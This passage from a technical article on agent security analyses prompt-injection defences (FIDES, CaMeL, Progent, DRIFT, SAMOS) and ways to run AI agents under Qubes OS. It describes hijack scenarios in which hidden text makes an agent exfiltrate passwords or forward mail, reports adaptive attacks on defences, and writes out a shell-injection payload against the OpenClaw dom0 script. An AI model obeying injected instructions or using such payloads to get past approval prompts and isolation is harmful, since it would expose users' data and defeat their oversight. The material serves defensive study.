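5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable. FIDES checks the rules and fills in the details.

CaMeL could also do this errand, because the owner's request describes both outcomes. FIDES has an advantage when the planning model must learn something before choosing its next step, although free text from the email would still make the context untrusted.

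Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES without its rules allowed 21, about as many as a tool filter, and FIDES with its rules allowed none. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
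| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, and the advantage grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1 model. But with GPT-4o it completed only 50% on average, compared with 84% for the agent without rules. Some of this loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

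The perfect security result also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of where the attacks would appear. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right.

### A same-origin rule for agents

Web browsers already track each page's origin, which is roughly its site's address, to enforce the same-origin policy. Trail of Bits proposed a version for agents in which the browser would keep a list of the origins of all pages and attachments in the agent's context, counting each file as a separate origin.

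- **No origin in the context:** the agent may send requests anywhere.
- **One origin:** the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- **Several origins:** the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

A web search returns text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would count it as several origins and allow it only when the context has none. The rule would affect the three errands like this:

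| Errand | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | reading it in webmail and replying there | replying after opening an attached PDF |
| Printer | reading reviews and ordering at one shop | opening a second shop to compare prices, or paying through a separate payment site |
| Recycling research | reading several pages on one site, or summarising the results of one search | opening any of the search results |

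The rule would stop a recycling article from making the assistant go to the mailbox, but not the supplier's email from making it forward other messages from the same webmail site.

The owner could avoid some of the restrictions by using a new context for each article. Another context could then combine the summaries from a dozen sites, since it would not need to send any requests. Tasks that move information from one site to another have no such easy workaround. Lee (2026) describes an agent that reads a page in one tab, processes its content and emails the result for the user. The rule would block that email even if the user had asked for it.

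Nobody has to label pages by hand, because the browser already knows their addresses. But Trail of Bits presents the rule as an idea that needs more research and reports no tests of it. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (April 2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that seven agentic browsers differed widely in how their agents could interact with web content.

### Attackers who adapt to the rules

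Most of these security results come from fixed attacks, which the attacker has not adapted to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such tests had already made earlier defences, which trained the model or filtered its input, look strong. When attackers adapted to twelve of those defences, they beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

In June 2026, Narisetty's team ran an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence enforced outside the model. They also compared CaMeL, FIDES and several other systems, but did not attack them. Ordinary code enforces Progent's rules on tool calls, but a language model writes the rules and may loosen them during the task. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine, approved step to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it.

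The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every attack goal in its setting, and ran each pair three times.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
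| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack failed to beat Progent. This may be due more to the attack's weakness than to Progent's strength, because the gentler wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. In the office setting, no attack worked even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack results. The drawbacks were clearer, as the agent completed far fewer tasks and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls for each one. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, bases its own security tools on this kind of defence.

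The adaptive test by Ma and colleagues, published the same month, covered ten defences. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DRIFT relies partly on a model that judges whether text conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to fool that model. Filters did worse, with attack success against one called DataFilter rising from 12.6% to 33.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

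CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat CaMeL, or their own label-tracking system ROPE, as long as the rules are correct. ROPE reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Both studies focused on the wording of attacks, so they provide little evidence about attackers who exploit a wrong label.

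### False content in a permitted action

Even when the rules are correct, an untrusted email can change the content of an action that they allow, though it cannot make CaMeL or FIDES take an action that they forbid. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails contains an instruction for the isolated model to write an empty summary. FIDES sends the empty summary because its rules allow untrusted text in the body of a message.

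A stricter rule can check each argument separately, for example by requiring the account number for every payment to come from a trusted source. The same rule would not work for the delivery date, because only the supplier knows it. If the email gives a false date, the assistant puts it in the calendar and the owner expects the delivery on the wrong day.

Hiding untrusted text can lead to bad decisions. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES gave the planning model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. The model flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without access to the payment's description. This broke no rule because the model had received only trusted data.

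An assistant's actions can also reveal secrets that its messages do not contain. If it orders a printer only when the bank balance is above $5,000, the shop learns something about the balance from the order. FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would essentially have stopped the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

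### Who sets the labels

Someone has to decide which data to trust, who may read it and what each tool may do with it. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) gives this job to the developer of each tool or the administrator who installs it. Its system, SAMOS, labels whole tools instead of individual pieces of data. A gateway between the agent and its tools tracks what the agent has read during a session and blocks forbidden combinations.

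Ntousakis applied SAMOS to an attack in which a public bug report on GitHub contained instructions for an agent to copy private files into a public project. Once the agent had read the report, the gateway blocked it from opening a private project. But one GitHub tool can read both public and private files, so a single label for that tool would be wrong for one of the two. The developer has to split the tool in two or make it report which kind of file it has opened. Ntousakis considers the manual work the system's main limitation.

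*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this work by having a second model judge whether each tool call fits the user's request. One of its checks is called "taint", the usual term for tracking untrusted data, but it does not track labels. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agent's usefulness fell by only 1.45% on average. However, the attacks followed fixed, handwritten patterns, and a model's judgement cannot offer the guarantee that a correct label can.

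Labeling untrusted data as trusted is more dangerous than the reverse. The assistant may refuse to order from the owner's price list if it is labeled untrusted, which is annoying but easy to notice. But when a stranger's email is labeled trusted, the rules let its instructions through and nothing looks wrong. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a stranger's email is trusted whenever a developer forgets to label it.

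Secrecy labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues assume that only an email's sender and recipients are allowed to read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but the label would be only as reliable as the detector.

Rules that track where data came from most commonly assume that whatever the user types is trusted. In Anthropic's February exercise, an employee pasted a phishing prompt into Claude Code. Because the employee was a legitimate user, a system that labels text by the channel it arrives through would have marked the attacker's instructions as trusted.

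## Running agents on Qubes: tags, policies and approval prompts

The simplest way to run an agent on Qubes is to give it its own qube. In the forum thread *How can i securly(albeit comparatively) use Claude , Claude code on QubesOs?*, a new user who needed Claude Code for work asked how risky it was. One reply explained that prompt injection could expose everything in the agent's qube, but that the damage would stay there. The office owner could run the recycling research this way without changing any Qubes rules.

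Some users want an agent to do more, such as set up new qubes or open pages in several of them. The agent then has to send requests to dom0, and someone has to decide which ones dom0 accepts.

### qubes-mcp

The open-source project qubes-mcp, by Alex Schose, lets an agent manage qubes that the owner reserves for it. *Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox* (Schose, 2026) lists creating qubes, building templates and moving files among its uses. The agent works through an MCP server in a qube called mcp-control and can manage only qubes tagged "ai-managed". A tag is a label that dom0 stores for a qube and can use in its policy. Schose wanted dom0 to enforce limits that otherwise depend on a user reading every command.

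Suppose the office owner asks the agent to set up a qube for the recycling research.

1. The model's output calls a tool on the server in mcp-control.
2. The server sends dom0 a qrexec request for the service `qmcp.SpawnAIManagedQube`.
3. dom0's policy allows the request and starts a small Python script, which Schose calls a wrapper.
4. The wrapper checks the template, the network qube and the disposable template that the new qube would use.
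5. The wrapper creates the qube, adds the "ai-managed" tag and confirms that the tag is there. If something goes wrong, it undoes the creation.
6. The server passes the result to the agent.

The wrapper adds the tag to every qube the agent creates, regardless of what the request contains, so hidden text cannot make the agent create a qube outside the group. The policy also denies every request from the agent to change a tag. Without that rule, a hijacked agent could tag the work qube and take over the mailbox.

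The agent cannot see untagged qubes. If it asks about the work qube, it gets "not found", the same as for a qube that doesn't exist. This keeps qube names private, which matters if someone names them after clients. A similar project is less strict. According to Glama's *Salt Bridge*, that project's agent can list every qube on the computer, with its network connection and IP address, but can run commands only in those the owner has approved.

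All tagged qubes connect to the internet through one qube, ai-net-router. The owner decides in dom0 whether the router connects through the ordinary firewall, Tor, a VPN or not at all, and the agent cannot change that choice. But Schose did not give the router a list of permitted destinations, and the agent can set the router's firewall rules. If the router is online, a hijacked agent can therefore send data from a tagged qube to any server. Schose has asked whether dom0 should enforce a minimum set of firewall rules, which would close part of this gap.

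The agent can also request a disposable for a single task. dom0 tags the disposable before giving the agent the disposable's name, and Qubes destroys it after the task.

### What works and what is still a plan

Schose divides the project into stages. The table shows their status on 31 May 2026, when Schose used *qubes-mcp design review* (2026) to ask the Qubes developers for comments.

| Stage | What it adds | Status |
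|---|---|---|
| A | creating, starting and stopping tagged qubes; hiding the others | tested |
| B | running commands as administrator in tagged qubes; copying files between them | tested |
| C | the single network exit | tested |
| D | cloning qubes; support for disposables | tested |
| E | sharing disks, USB devices and microphones between tagged qubes; single-task disposables | tested |
| F | changing more of a qube's settings; a filtered feed of system events | tested |
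| G | hardening mcp-control; remote login over Tor | designed |
| H | access from a phone app over Tor | designed |

"Tested" is Schose's word, and the posts describe no trial in which a hijacked agent tried to escape. Schose designed the boundaries but used AI to help write the code. The missing part of stage G matters because an attacker who takes over mcp-control can send requests directly to the wrappers in dom0.

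The project grew from nine dom0 services on 25 May to eleven on 31 May. The September index of *qubes-devel*, the Qubes OS developers' mailing list, shows that the review ended on 25 June with a message from Schose about write access.

### OpenClaw in three parts

The forum post *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System* proposes a different arrangement for OpenClaw. A "brain" qube called sys-clawd runs the agent and holds its access keys. It has an internet connection but no private data. A script in dom0 accepts three kinds of request from sys-clawd: open a web address, run a web search, or install a program. It carries them out in a target qube, such as the owner's work qube.

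The post gives dom0 two policy rules. One allows read-only status checks automatically, and the other requires the user's approval for every change. The post claims that injected commands have "no path to execution" and gives the example of a command that deletes every file. The script would reject that command because its first word is not one of the three permitted actions.

An attacker can put a command inside a permitted action instead. To open a web address, the script runs this line, where `$param` is the address from the agent:

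`qvm-run -q -a "$target_vm" "qubes-open-url '$param'"`

The script never checks the address. Suppose hidden text leads the agent to supply this one:

`https://example.com'; touch surprise; echo '`

The quotation mark after `.com` ends the address early, so the target qube receives three commands:

`qubes-open-url 'https://example.com'; touch surprise; echo ''`

The second command creates an empty file called "surprise". An attacker could replace that command with one that uploads the owner's documents. The search action has the same flaw. The installation action is worse, because it runs as administrator and has no quotation marks around the program's name.

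The injected command runs in the target qube, so it does not give the attacker control of dom0. But the script checks only that the qube's name consists of letters, digits and hyphens, so the agent could target the work qube, or a template whose software many other qubes use.

A safer script would start the browser directly, without a shell to interpret the text. In August 2026, Demi Marie Obenour recommended `qvm-run --no-shell` to a user who asked on the Qubes OS mailing list how to run commands in other qubes from dom0. The script would also need a list of qubes the agent may use. Even then, the agent could open a malicious page in any qube on the list.

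### What the approval dialog leaves out

The "ask" rule still requires the user to approve the request before the script runs. But dom0 applies its policy before the script receives the action, the qube's name and the address as input, so the dialog can show only that sys-clawd is requesting a service called `custom.ClawdWrite` in dom0. The user sees the same dialog whether the request is to open a video in one qube or install a program in another.

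For installations, the script displays a notification with the program's name and the target qube, but only after the user has approved the request, and it starts the installation without waiting for an answer. The rule might not work as printed, because it has a comma where Qubes OS's documentation has a space.

Salt Bridge handles this better by putting the target qube's name in the qrexec argument, so dom0's policy can allow requests for one qube and deny them for another before any script starts. However, it has no approval prompts for individual commands, and according to its documentation, prompt injection can reach every qube on the approved list.

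### When reading does the harm

One reply to the OpenClaw post objected that reading is not automatically safe, and gave the example of a password file. The post limits its read service to status checks, but a user might later extend it to files. The policy would then allow every read without an approval prompt, and the contents would go to the qube that holds both the agent and its internet connection. Hidden text in a recycling article could make the agent fetch the passwords from the work qube and send them over the internet, and the owner would see no dialog.

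Users would have a strong reason to extend the read service. The post suggests asking the agent to draft an email in one qube and research pelicans in another, but the printed script has no action for drafting and returns nothing from the target qubes. The agent could open a page about pelicans but could not read it, so the owner would have to give it read access to make it useful for research.

### Adding code to dom0

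Both designs add scripts to dom0 that handle requests from a qube exposed to prompt injection, and a bug in one of these scripts can give the attacker control of the whole computer.

The Qubes developers have made such mistakes themselves. Qubes OS reported that the August 2026 flaw in copying files out of dom0 affected every release. Less than three weeks later, the developers published a bulletin saying that a tool for opening files in other qubes might treat an attacker's text as formatting instructions. De Gregorio says the project has long tried to keep such code small, and every script added for an agent makes it larger.

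An older bulletin is more relevant to an agent that manages qubes. Since version 4.0, Qubes has had an Admin API, a set of services through which dom0 can let a less trusted qube manage others. Qubes OS's *QSB 066* (2021) found that dom0 copied some of a qube's settings, such as its kernel options, into a configuration file without neutralising special characters. This was harmless while only dom0 could change the settings, but a management qube with permission to change them could alter other parts of the file and, in the worst case, run code in dom0.

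A hijacked agent in mcp-control would be in the same position as that management qube. The wrappers in qubes-mcp can reduce the risk by rejecting bad values, but they also give an attacker new code to send input to. Salt Bridge, which its documentation says was built by Claude, adds twelve service scripts. The documentation warns that bugs in these scripts could let the agent reach more qubes than the owner intended.

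### A Qubes developer's review

Marek Marczykowski-Górecki, one of the main Qubes developers, replied to Schose on 1 June 2026. He called qubes-mcp an interesting idea but said he would be very careful about letting current models change a system without someone checking what they do. He wrote that models quite often delete important data by mistake, and that prompt injection was a further risk.

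Other users have noticed agents making mistakes on Qubes. One of them started the *Qubes OS Agent Skills Repository*, a collection of instructions to "help AI agents stop getting Qubes wrong". An agent that confuses a template with an app qube could do damage even without an attacker.

Marczykowski-Górecki accepted that keeping the agent away from sensitive qubes limits the harm, but he expected people to want help with their "actual qubes, not just empty mockups." The office owner, for example, would have to tag the work qube before the agent could answer the supplier's email, and the tag would give the agent administrator rights over the qube that holds the mailbox.

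Tagging the work qube would also expose it to any instructions hidden in the recycling articles. qubes-mcp has a single tag, so an agent that does both tasks in one context could carry out those instructions in the work qube. The owner could avoid this by using a separate agent, control qube and tag for each task.

Marczykowski-Górecki asked whether Schose meant to let any tagged qube copy files to any other, or only to and from mcp-control. Under the broader rule, malware in one tagged qube can send a malicious file straight to another, even if the agent is working properly. The narrower rule would stop this, but every transfer would pass through mcp-control, the qube that sends requests to dom0. Neither rule would contain a hijacked agent, because it can already run commands in all the tagged qubes.

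**Fewer wrappers.** Qubes policy can use tags without any extra scripts in dom0. This rule from the reply lets mcp-control start tagged qubes and no others:

`admin.vm.Start * mcp-control @tag:ai-managed allow target=dom0`

Another built-in feature, `tag-created-with`, tags every qube that mcp-control creates. Together, these features could replace part of Schose's code with code the Qubes developers already maintain. But qrexec policy cannot restrict the value an agent gives to a setting. For example, it can allow or forbid changes to a qube's network connection, but it cannot require the agent to choose ai-net-router. Enforcing that choice still requires a wrapper or another extension to dom0.

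An agent could in principle detect a hidden qube by timing the answer "not found", which may take slightly longer when the qube exists because dom0 then also has to check its tag. Marczykowski-Górecki was not sure how measurable the difference would be in practice, but otherwise thought this way of hiding qubes should work.

**Changes to the system.** He suggested separating read access from better-protected write access, or asking the user to confirm destructive actions. dom0 can easily prompt the user before the agent deletes a qube, because that is a distinct request. Prompting before the agent deletes a file is much harder, because the agent does so with a command inside the qube, and dom0's policy receives only a request to run a command.

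Marczykowski-Górecki also suggested having the agent write a playbook for Ansible, a program that configures computers from a written list of changes. The user could read the whole list before running it, instead of judging one step at a time. He saw a problem with this too, because reviewing the playbook takes time and expertise, and a user who had both might not have needed the agent.

### How well people check an agent's requests

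Claude Code began with nearly the same rule as the one in the OpenClaw post. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of an agent's requests are harmless. Suppose one of 1,000 approval prompts comes from an attack and the user refuses 70. A user who refuses at random has a 7% chance of stopping the attack, while a careful user might refuse 70 prompts that include it. Both approve 93% of prompts, so Anthropic's observation about falling attention is more worrying than the approval rate.

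Anthropic then added the sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. Claude Code no longer had to ask users to approve most commands because the sandbox limited what those commands could do. The 84% figure does not measure whether users judged the remaining prompts any better.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Interrupting can save a programming project from a bad change, since the programmer can usually restore the old version. It would not help the office owner if the agent had already forwarded the correspondence.

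Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces some human approvals, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go further than the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

### Transfer prompts and command prompts

Qubes prompts the user much less about actions inside a qube than about transfers between qubes. By default, a program in a qube can get administrator rights without the user's approval. A reply in *Contributing to hardening AppVMs templates* explains that an attacker who can run code in a qube already has access to most of what is in it. Users can turn on a dom0 prompt for administrator commands, but this would add little protection, whereas prompts about transfers protect the other qubes.

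| | Qubes prompt about a transfer | Agent's prompt about a command |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | the user has just started a copy | the agent is in the middle of a task |
| What the user sees | the service and the qubes involved | the command |
| What the user has to judge | whether these qubes should exchange files | what the command will do |
| What the user may miss | harmful contents in the file | effects of other programs that the command starts |

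The office owner can probably judge a transfer prompt. If dom0 shows a prompt to copy a file from the work qube to the untrusted qube, and the owner has not just tried to copy anything, the owner should refuse. But the same person might have no idea whether a long command that deletes temporary files is safe.

Some Qubes settings are just as hard to judge. In *DomU modifying its own qvm-features?*, qubist (2026) asked how a qube could change its own settings after the user clicked a confirmation. Marczykowski-Górecki advised against it because the settings do different things and sometimes interact in complicated ways. Stage F of qubes-mcp lets an agent change settings of this kind, and users would have the same trouble judging a prompt for each change.

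Transfer prompts also become less useful when an agent starts the transfers. The owner can no longer treat an unexpected dialog as a warning, because the agent's legitimate requests are unexpected too. If an agent moved a dozen research files a day, its owner would soon click "OK" out of habit.

The owner can keep prompts rare by writing a policy that decides most cases automatically. No errand requires copying files from the work qube to the untrusted qube, so dom0 can deny those copies without a prompt. It can show prompts only for the occasional transfer from work to shopping, such as a note listing the printer cartridges the supplier recommends. The owner would probably recognise and approve that request, but the dialog would not show the note, which could still contain the attacker's instructions.
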